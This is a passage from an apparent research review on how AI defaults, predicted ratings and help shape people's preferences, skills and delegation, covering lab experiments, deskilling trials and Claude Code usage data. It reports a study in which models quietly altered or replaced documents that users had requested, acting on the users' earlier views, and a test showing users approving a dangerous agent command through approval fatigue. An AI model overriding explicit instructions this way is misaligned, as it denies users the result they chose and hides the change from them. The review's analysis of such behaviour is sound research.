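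Comparisons between defaults can also be wrong, even if the average answers are right. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that changing the treatment in a simulated experiment can also change who the simulated user is. If one prompt mentions an assistant that asks first and another mentions one that acts alone, the language model may simulate a more technically confident person in the second case. The difference in answers then reflects both the default and the difference between the people. Researchers can check for this by asking about something the default couldn't have affected, such as the user's education. If those answers differ between the two groups, the groups contain different kinds of people. Specifying the relevant characteristics in advance reduces the problem considerably.

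Preference shift is even harder to simulate, because the same simulated person has to change realistically over months. In some simulators, the researcher controls the change directly. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems built on language models, describes adjusting how fast a simulated user's memory fades to model drifting interests. If a penalty performs well on such users, that shows only that it works at the rate of drift the researcher chose.

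## Laboratory experiments on showing people predictions and defaults

To measure how much a forecast or default influences people, researchers have to show them one and compare what they then choose or say they like. Much of this work concerns predicted ratings, because a film or television service can show a user her predicted rating before she watches something and ask for her actual rating afterwards.

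### Predicted ratings

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched it, and rated it immediately. The first experiment used invented predictions. Low predictions lowered viewers' ratings, but high ones didn't raise them, according to the team's slides on the project, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*.

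In the second experiment, a working recommender predicted each viewer's rating, and the researchers moved the prediction up or down by 1.5 stars before displaying it. They measured the response as "rating drift", the viewer's rating minus the recommender's original prediction. If the recommender predicts 3 stars, the screen shows 4.5, and the viewer gives 3.5, the drift is +0.5. One viewer's drift could be a mistake by the recommender, but such mistakes should be about equally common among viewers who saw raised and lowered predictions. A difference in average drift between the two groups is therefore an effect of the display.

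The third experiment used jokes and varied the size of the alteration for each participant, and the effect grew linearly with the alteration. In a later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) reported that ratings moved by an average of about 0.35 stars for each star added to or taken off the prediction, with similar results for films, television, songs and jokes. At that rate, viewers who saw predictions 1.5 stars too high would give ratings about one star higher than viewers who saw predictions 1.5 stars too low.

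Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people's judgments move towards a number they have just seen. In the classic demonstration, people guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, and those who had first considered whether it was above or below 65% guessed higher than those who had considered 10%. The usual explanation is that people are unsure of the answer and adjust from the given number until they reach something plausible. It fits less well when someone has just watched the programme she is rating. The effect in the 2013 experiments also depended on how reliable viewers thought the recommender was, so they seem to have treated the prediction partly as information. If the same holds for delegation, a forecast from an assistant with a good record would influence people more than the same forecast from a new one.

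Someone might give a programme a higher rating without having enjoyed it more. The group's experiments on willingness to pay make this explanation less likely. Participants named their own price, from 0 to 99 cents, for songs they could actually buy. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price they offered by almost 20%, and the effect persisted when they had to listen to a sample first. They saw stars and answered in cents, so they can't have been copying the number. However, they could lose at most 99 cents, and they might reasonably have taken a high rating as a sign that they would come to like the song.

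### Numbers, graphics and reasons

The way a service displays a prediction changes how much it biases people. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven display designs. None removed the bias, but graphics produced less of it than numbers. In one example from these experiments, described in Goizueta Business School's *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, some participants saw a joke's predicted rating as a score out of five and others as a position on a scale from "hate it" to "love it". The bias was also stronger when people gave their own rating in the same format as the prediction.

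Ranked lists may avoid this bias if they don't show ratings. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) found no discernible bias in how much people said they liked items when a list presented them as top recommendations without ratings. Adding numerical ratings to the list brought the bias back.

In another experiment with jokes, showing participants a personal prediction biased their ratings about as much as showing them the average of other people's ratings. Showing both produced no more bias than showing one, although participants seemed to give the personal prediction more weight. An assistant's message that "most people let me send these" might therefore bias a user's choice about as much as "you usually let me send these".

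These results suggest that an assistant should not display "94% likely that you want me to send this" if the developer plans to learn from the user's next answer. But hiding the number would also hide how unsure the assistant was, and it would not remove any influence the preset has on the answer.

The reasons shown with an option can also influence what people choose. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) asked 129 people which of 400 films they had seen and liked, then gave each person 12 choices among three unseen films. A recommender had estimated which of the three the person would like most and least. Each film normally came with two good points and two bad points from reviews, but for one randomly chosen film, the researchers changed the balance to as much as four to none. This significantly affected which film people picked, and the effect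 was larger when the points appeared in a list than in prose. Every point came from real reviews, so an assistant could steer a user towards delegation by selecting which reasons to show, without stating anything false. However, the participants were choosing an imaginary free rental and never watched the films.

### Preference pollution

Recommenders learn from the ratings people give after watching something, and treat those ratings as people's true preferences. Adomavicius and colleagues call the influence of seeing a predicted rating beforehand "preference pollution". This influence makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the recommender shows her a prediction of 4, which moves her rating 35% of the way towards 4. She gives 3.35 stars, so the measured error is 0.65 stars instead of 1.

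In this simple case, retraining reduces the recommender's error. If it learned from her rating and she rated the programme again, the error would fall to 0.35 stars and then to about 0.12, because anchoring pulls people towards the forecast and the forecast is moving back towards 3. The consultant's default described earlier behaves differently because it always adds to delegation, so its stable point is above the consultant's original rate.

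In practice, a viewer rates a programme once, and the extra 0.35 stars is then used in predictions about other programmes and other viewers. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in those predictions, but they would cancel less if low predictions pulled ratings down and high ones failed to raise them, as in the first television experiment. A seller could also exploit the effect by displaying inflated predictions for its more profitable products, since the resulting ratings would seem to justify them.

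According to the review, most studies measure the bias immediately, and little research has checked whether it lasts a day, a week or a month. These experiments are strong evidence that a forecast can change a stated preference within one session, but they don't show whether it can create a lasting desire.

### How strongly defaults work, and why

Defaults can influence people even when no prediction is shown. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out choice, where people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they got it only if they asked. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

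The consultant's invented figures, 80% with the preset and 30% without, are 50 points apart. If the gap were 27 points, retraining would settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.27), or about 41%, instead of 60%, so the loop would raise her delegation by about a third instead of doubling it.

The results varied very widely around the average, though. Forty-six of the 58 were positive, ten were not statistically significant, and two were negative. About 98% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, possibly because people hold environmental preferences more firmly.

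Researchers have disputed averages like this one for nudges in general. Published replies to a meta-analysis of all kinds of nudges argued that the average effect could be as low as zero after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. Data Colada, a research blog, rejects both the original and the corrected averages as meaningless because they combine studies of very different things. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) similarly treats such an average as at best the centre of a wide range, which can't predict the effect of any one intervention. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own set of studies and found signs that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they warn that such checks are less reliable when results vary this much. It seems safe to conclude that defaults often have large effects, but not to use the 27-point average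 to predict the effect of a default in an email assistant.

Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three explanations for why people keep a default:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes less thought and work than changing it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarized statement.
- **Implied endorsement.** People take the default as advice from whoever set it, so it works less well when they distrust that person or organization.
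- **Reference point.** People come to see the default as what they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design involved endorsement, effort and a reference point. Defaults had larger effects when they implied an endorsement or looked like the existing state of affairs, which is the reference point. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against its having an effect because few studies varied how hard it was to switch. The ratings were rough, and the result for the reference point was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method.

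Whether the default has changed the consultant's preferences depends on which explanation applies. If she keeps automatic sending only because the setting is hard to find, her preferences haven't changed. If she takes the default as a sign that the assistant handles such messages well, her beliefs have changed, perhaps on poor evidence. If she now thinks of writing her own replies as giving something up, the default has begun to change how she values the alternatives. A default based on a prediction about her could be a stronger endorsement, because it implies advice about her in particular.

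### Whether accepting a default creates a taste

A person who picks an expensive option may conclude that she likes quality and choose an expensive option again. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues (2020) found that accepting a default mostly doesn't have this effect. If it did, defaults could directly create wants.

In one experiment, 1,589 people planned an imaginary trip to Toronto. The two main groups chose a hotel and then a rental car. The four-star hotel cost only $5 a night more than the three-star one, so over 90% took it whether or not it was preselected. Any difference in car choice between the groups therefore had to come from the preselection rather than the hotel itself.

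| Before choosing a car | Share choosing the luxury car |
|---|---|
| No hotel choice yet | 31.6% |
| Chose a hotel, nothing preselected | 45.1% |
| Chose a hotel, four-star option preselected | 33.3% |

Making an active choice raised demand for the luxury car by 13.5 percentage points. When the better hotel was preselected and labelled as a recommendation, demand for the car rose by only 1.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

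An experiment with 1,566 people configuring an imaginary sofa had a similar result. Preselecting the expensive frame didn't change how many people took it, but it reduced the share who then chose the expensive fabric from 77% to 69%. The average sofa was $16 cheaper. People who rejected the default for the cheaper frame were also more likely to choose the cheaper fabric than people who picked that frame with nothing preselected. Rejecting a default may make people think harder about what they want.

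Donkers and colleagues also worked with a carmaker whose customers configured cars online, at an average price of about €58,000. Customers were much more likely to choose an option if it was preselected. After actively choosing an expensive option, they became less sensitive to price in the next step, but after accepting an expensive default they became more sensitive. The site always showed a running total, and Donkers and colleagues think customers were keeping to a budget. The comparison is weaker than those in the experiments because the customers who saw no defaults were those who had declined to try a test version of the site.

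This is evidence against the simplest account of how a predicted default could make someone want something. If the assistant sends the consultant's replies and she does nothing, she hasn't made an active choice that could lead her to conclude that she likes delegating. But participants made their second choice soon after the first, before they could lose a skill, reorganize their work or form a habit, so the experiments provide little evidence about dependence, deskilling or habituation.

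### A preset drawn from the user's own history

Donkers and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same defaults. In the permission study, Wu and colleagues predicted individual answers but never showed participants the predictions. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to studying a predicted default. It examines what happens when an assistant acts on a user's past position after the user has changed their mind.

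Yang first tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which now have successors. Each model spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement. The models produced the document in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those documents contained unrequested changes. When five of the models got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they produced every document. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's email announced a pause or delay instead, and only nine emails carried out the decision as stated.

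Yang then tested the effect on 360 people, using scripted responses instead of a live model. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and worked with the assistant on a letter supporting it. After the main investor pulled out $6,000, every participant chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's response to this request differed between groups.

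| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing | Favoured suspension at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% | 43% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% | 65% |
| Reopened the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 45% | 57% |
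| Openly resisted | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

The substituted letter worked much like a predicted default, although Yang doesn't describe it as one. The assistant preset the option that fitted the user's history, and the option took effect unless the user noticed and objected. Participants who got this letter rated the assistant no more inclined to question their decision than did participants who got the letter they had asked for. A developer who relied on users' complaints or satisfaction ratings to detect such a default could easily miss it. But an ordinary default doesn't contradict an instruction the user has just given, so the 75% is not an estimate of how well ordinary defaults work.

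The last column is the experiment's closest measure of whether people's preferences changed. After the substituted letter, 70% favoured suspension, compared with 43% after the letter they had asked for. But Yang asked them after they had acted, so some may have adjusted their answer to fit a letter they had already sent. Eleven of the 45 who sent the suspension letter still said they wanted to cancel. Openly reopening the decision also moved people towards suspension, and the data aren't enough to establish that the hidden change moved them further. No real money depended on the decision, and 43% changed their minds even when the assistant did as they asked, which suggests that many didn't hold it firmly.

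When the assistant asked for permission first, 61% of people went on to send a letter, compared with 88% of those who got a draft immediately. Part of the gap may come from the extra step, since people who were asked got no draft until they answered. A company that judged defaults by the share of tasks completed would prefer the silent substitution, at 87%, to asking.

### Belief in the assistant

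People may also delegate more because they have come to think the assistant is good. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with the same simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and participants either answered each one themselves or let the assistant answer. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

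Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far each estimate should move. If *m* is the current belief, *n* the weight a person gives to what she believed at the start, and *t* the number of answers seen so far, including the new one, the belief should change by

(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *t*),

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who starts at 60% with a weight of 9 should move up by 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points, after one correct answer. Biswas and colleagues worked out each participant's starting weight by asking what she would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. On average, participants moved in the right direction by only about half the distance the rule requires.

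Their beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems strict, since the assistant was the same and good work on one task is some evidence of general competence. In a real product, though, the consultant could come to trust the assistant with difficult letters because it schedules well, before she has seen it write any.

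Belief predicted delegation better than self-confidence did. In a model that included both, a 10-point increase in belief went with about 21% higher odds of letting the AI answer, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs rather than assigning them at random, so these figures are associations. The link between belief and delegation held after they accounted for participants' general trust in automation.

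Slow updating makes rising delegation harder to interpret. A user whose beliefs lag behind the evidence may keep increasing her delegation after the assistant has stopped improving, which could look like a growing taste for delegation. Slow updating also weakens the test that uses news of the assistant's mistakes to tell trust from taste. If the consultant's beliefs move only half as far as the news warrants, she may cut her delegation only a little even if she delegates out of trust, so a weak response would be poor evidence that her taste had changed.

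The experiment measured delegation directly but did not test defaults, because participants had to choose each time and neither option was preset. They could also earn up to £3 in bonuses and saw the correct answer after every question, whether or not they had delegated it. The consultant rarely gets such clear feedback on the letters her assistant sends.

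## Experiments that remove AI help and test what people can still do

An assistant's log never contains the work a user would have done without it, so it is of little use for measuring dependence or deskilling. Researchers instead use withdrawal tests. They assign AI help at random, so that people with and without it are similar on average, then remove it without warning and give everyone the same test. Any difference in results beyond what chance would produce is an effect of having had the help.

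These experiments need a comparison group that worked unaided throughout, because performance drops when almost any useful aid is removed. The drop is evidence of deskilling only to the extent that people end up performing worse than that group. Testing people while they still have the tool does not show what they can do without it. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, cite an argument that much of the research reporting learning benefits from generative AI made the mistake of testing people this way.

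Whether people expect to be tested without help also affects the result. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which an external aid improved people's immediate performance but worsened their results on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew about the test beforehand, even if they had to use the aid. Removing help without warning therefore measures the harm to someone who expects the help to continue, as most people with a default presumably do.

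### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online trials lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the same three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. The second trial repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

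| Trial | Solved after removal, AI group | Solved, group without AI | Skipped after removal, AI group | Skipped, group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in skip rates in the second trial (*P* = 0.24). A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the solve rate reflects both ability and persistence. Dividing the second trial's solve rates by the share of problems attempted gives about 79% correct for the AI group and 83% for the others. Wrong answers therefore account for somewhat more of the six-point gap in solve rates than skipping does.

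The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions. But such people could stay in the AI group by copying answers. The AI group lost 6 of its 191 members and the comparison group lost 43 of 163, counting a few who failed an attention check, which left the comparison group with more skilled people. If those 43 would have solved a tenth of the test problems, including them would have lowered the comparison group's solve rate from 74% to 57% and closed the gap with the AI group.

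The second trial fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had AI, and using only those to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of their participants, 11.7% and 12.9%. The comparison group also got a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost AI. With these changes, the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points. The second trial gives a better estimate of the effect on fractions.

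Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second trial how they had used the tool. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%. The remaining 12% reported not using it and solved 89%. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that these differences came from how people used the tool, because the groups had not differed at the start.

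That conclusion is too strong, and Liu and colleagues caution that the pattern is not necessarily causal. Participants chose how to use the AI, and three easy problems are a poor measure of motivation. Someone in a hurry might both ask for answers and skip problems. The non-users worked unaided, like the comparison group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. The AI's answers can't have caused that gap, so it probably reflects differences in who chose not to use the AI.

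All three trials tested people immediately after removing the AI. Some of the effect may be annoyance at losing the AI, which could pass within minutes. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts hours or days.

### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which researchers assigned nearly a thousand high school students to different kinds of help. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards. The tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A third group had only its usual resources. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm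 Learning*, a summary of the study.

During practice, students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the no-AI group, and those with GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the no-AI group. The GPT Tutor students' scores were statistically the same as the no-AI group's, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

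This is better evidence than the fraction trial's split by use that the form of help matters, although the two tools differed in several ways, so the hints may not explain the whole difference. The safeguards prevented most of the harm, but students who had them did no better on the exam than students without AI, even though their practice grades had more than doubled. Practice grades alone would therefore have led a school to think both tools were working.

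### Programmers and their own code

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of skill formation, draws on a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. It reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and didn't finish the learning task significantly faster. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, though with so few people the true effect could be much smaller. Developers who delegated to the AI scored lowest, but here too they had chosen how to use it, so delegation may not have caused their low scores.

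Oertel and colleagues tested whether people understand code they have just produced. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. They didn't know that a comprehension test would follow. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them. On average, people finished 20% faster with code they had written themselves than with code they had generated with the chatbot, and found 11% more errors. Comprehension was significantly worse among those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task.

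The chatbot was a small open model with reasoning turned off, so participants probably had to do more of the work than they would with current coding agents. In another study, cited by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. This fits the idea that people understand less of the result when the AI acts more autonomously.

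People can also become dependent in this way without losing their skills. A developer who doesn't know how her program works may need help to change it, even if she programs as well as ever. The consultant may need her assistant for the next letter to a client it has dealt with for six months, because she no longer knows what it has promised on her behalf. A test of her writing would not detect this dependence.

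*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a task people hand over to AI. Its software divides a recorded session into *n* steps and estimates how many steps, *m*, an average user would need without AI. The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, so cutting an estimated 20 steps to 12 gives 0.4. Among 40 freelance developers, higher scores generally went with poorer understanding of the finished program. Some developers with fairly high scores still understood their program well, and they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. Neither comparison establishes what caused the differences in understanding.

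### A forecast that disappears

The aid in the next experiment was a forecast, which is also what a predicted default is based on, but participants still had to make every decision. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, had 291 people play 12 investment games of five rounds each, choosing between a stock and a bond in each round. Four fictional experts gave opinions, and participants could earn more by working out when each expert was reliable. In the first six games, about half the participants also saw a model's forecast, which was right about 85% of the time, but after that the forecast was removed without warning.

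People with the forecast made the better choice 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those without it. In the last six games, when nobody had the forecast, the figures were 61.9% and 65.1%. The aided group fell by almost 10 points but ended only 3.2 points below the comparison group, so most of the drop came from losing a good forecast.

People with the forecast learned something about the experts, but less than those who had to work everything out alone. In their first game without the forecast, they chose correctly 61% of the time, while the comparison group had started at 56%. In the terms used here, this is deskilling by failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one.

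The gap was 4 to 5 points in the first two games after removal and later shrank. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the aided group caught up. But neither group improved significantly over those six games, so the narrowing may be due to chance. Their test of the 3.2-point gap also appears to treat each of a person's 30 decisions as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

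Chance also provided a way around the self-selection problem in the fraction trial, because the first forecast happened to be wrong for about 12% of the aided group. These people later overruled the forecast 25.9% of the time, against 20.4% for the others, although it was no less accurate for them from then on. After the forecasts stopped, they chose correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the rest of the aided group. This suggests that relying less on an aid preserves learning, but the result rests on about 18 people and is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

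### Help that does little harm, or some good

Unrestricted AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students with access to ordinary ChatGPT then scored 6.3 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations. A week later, their lead was 0.27 standard deviations.

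These students used AI differently from most people in the fraction trial. Of those with access, 44% used it to explain difficult concepts and only 16% to draft text. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. They also knew that they would be tested and that correct answers would improve their chances of winning $100 prizes. The people doing fractions had no such incentive to learn. Someone who delegates email is more like the people doing fractions, because she wants the messages dealt with and isn't trying to get better at writing them.

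Hints can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people practising mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The ChatGPT group's gains were not significantly different from those of people who received help written by human tutors.

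Evidence from older tools suggests that people do not always lose the skills they hand to a machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But a classroom is a favourable setting, because a teacher can decide when pupils use the calculator and what they must still practise. With an email assistant that acts by default, no emails are set aside for the user to practise on.

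Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might differ from calculators because it can also take over the composition of thought, which calculators left to people. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because people whose abilities are declining stop using it.

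Few of these trials involve anyone like the consultant, who has written letters for years. Most tested students, or skills that participants had only just begun to learn. For evidence on experienced people, Margondai and colleagues cite aviation and a contested observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. In aviation, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and decide what to do next. Randomized trials therefore provide much stronger evidence that AI help can stop people from acquiring a skill than that it erodes one they have practised for years.

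### Whether people then want more help

Measuring ability and persistence doesn't show whether people want to delegate. In the fraction trials, participants could solve a problem or skip it, and skipped problems went unsolved. A higher skip rate shows less willingness to work unaided, which is different from wanting an AI to do the work. None of the tests described so far let people choose afterwards between doing a task and delegating it.

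A chess experiment comes closest to measuring how demand for AI help changes over time. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes how Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess students 12 weeks of training. All the students got automatic tips from an AI at key moments, and one group could also click a button for help at any time. Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. Requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, even though students knew they were relying on it too much.

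This looks like the loop in which depending on help makes people want more of it, but lost skill can't be the whole explanation, because these students were getting better at chess while they asked for more help. They may have formed a habit or come to find unaided play too slow. Many said that clicking the button made training less rewarding, and the group with the button played 24% fewer training games than the other group. The other group had no button, so we can't tell how much demand for help would have risen without the earlier help.

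Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been allowed to use AI while learning broke the rules more often during the test that followed. Because students were randomly assigned, the earlier access probably caused this. But those students' computers had a ChatGPT account already open in a browser tab, while the other students' computers had Google instead, so either convenience or a stronger wish for help could explain the difference. Some of the rule-breaking might also have raised the AI group's scores on that first test.

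Reliance also grew during the investment games. *The Dependency Dilemma* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2026), the published version of that study, reports that the chance of a participant overruling the forecast fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each game. The chance of overruling a wrong forecast fell by about 2 points, although that estimate is less certain. People followed the forecast more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. They may have been getting used to the forecast, or learning to trust it because it was usually right. The result isn't evidence that they kept wanting the forecast after it was removed, because they had no way to ask for it back.

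Losing a skill can make a person want to delegate only if the loss affects how they compare doing the task with delegating it. Kuhn and colleagues describe handing over mental work as a decision, rarely a deliberate one, that depends on how people judge their own ability and the effort involved. The loss therefore has to last until the next decision, and the person has to notice it, at least as extra effort. If the assistant writes every letter, the consultant may never notice that she has become slower.

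The loss of skill also has to be large enough to change her choice. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to write a letter and 12 to check one by the assistant, and the pleasure of writing is worth 25 minutes to her. Subtracting 25 from 30 leaves 5 minutes, which is less than 12, so she writes. If she slows down to 35 minutes, the result is 10 and she still writes. At 40 minutes it is 15, so she would rather delegate, even though she enjoys writing as much as ever.

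Noticing the loss could also lead people to rely on AI less. Some participants interviewed by Oertel and colleagues dealt with their poor understanding of generated code by changing how they used AI or avoiding it. The chess students, however, knew about the problem and still asked for more help.

Demand can also rise when skill stays the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder and delegating becomes more attractive each time. They did not test this. Padmakumar and colleagues did show that time pressure increases offloading. Developers with one hour for a task had an average offloading score of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours. The consultant's extra clients could put her under similar pressure even if she has lost no skill.

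Researchers could test directly whether lost skill leads people to hand more work to AI by adding a choice to the withdrawal design. After the unaided test, they would show both groups the assistant's accuracy, then let everyone decide, problem by problem, whether to do the work or hand it over. If the group that had AI earlier handed over more, the researchers could give a random half of that group enough practice to match the comparison group's ability. If those who practised then handed over fewer problems, lost skill was probably part of the cause. If they still handed over many despite their recovered ability, habit or a changed sense of effort would be a better explanation.

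## Usage records, surveys and interviews about growing delegation

Companies also keep records of people delegating their own work, with no researcher deciding who gets help. Some of the most detailed published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent originally asked for approval before doing either. Users who wanted fewer requests had to change the settings. Growth in automatic approval was therefore a move away from the default, and people's tendency to keep defaults would have slowed it.

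### Automatic approval in a coding agent

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

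Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this account. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and only 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves. This is roughly what one would expect of people who have learned that a tool is reliable but still watch it, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less.

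However, interruptions partly replace refusals. If a user reviews each action before it runs, sees three requests per work step and refuses 3% of them, she stops the agent in about 9% of steps without ever interrupting it. The higher interruption rate among experienced users therefore doesn't show that they supervise the agent more closely overall.

A refusal rate of 3% is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently do use a veto when deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to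 do it.

The 97% could mean that nearly all requests are fine or that users have stopped reading them. To find out which, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

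This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue (habituation to permission requests), because the test request was dangerous whenever it appeared. However, the testers had none of their own files at stake, and those who saw 50 requests may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster. After 50 harmless requests, a tester also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, so the fall in refusals may reflect learned trust as well as habit.

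The earlier calculation about unopposed replies also applies to the approval rate. Suppose users approve every request they want and refuse an unwanted one with probability *q*. If they approve 97% of requests, the share of unwanted requests is 0.03/*q*. That is 3% if users refuse every unwanted request, 18% if they refuse 17% of them, and 60% if they refuse 5%. The real share is probably near the low end, because most requests are routine and developers may protect their own files better than testers do. But the approval rate alone can't establish that, so it is a poor basis for predicting what a user wants to delegate.

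Many users had also turned off some permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Writing a rule is deliberate, so it is better evidence of what users want than clicking "approve". But people may write a rule to get through a few tedious hours of work, and it then also covers requests they never had in mind.

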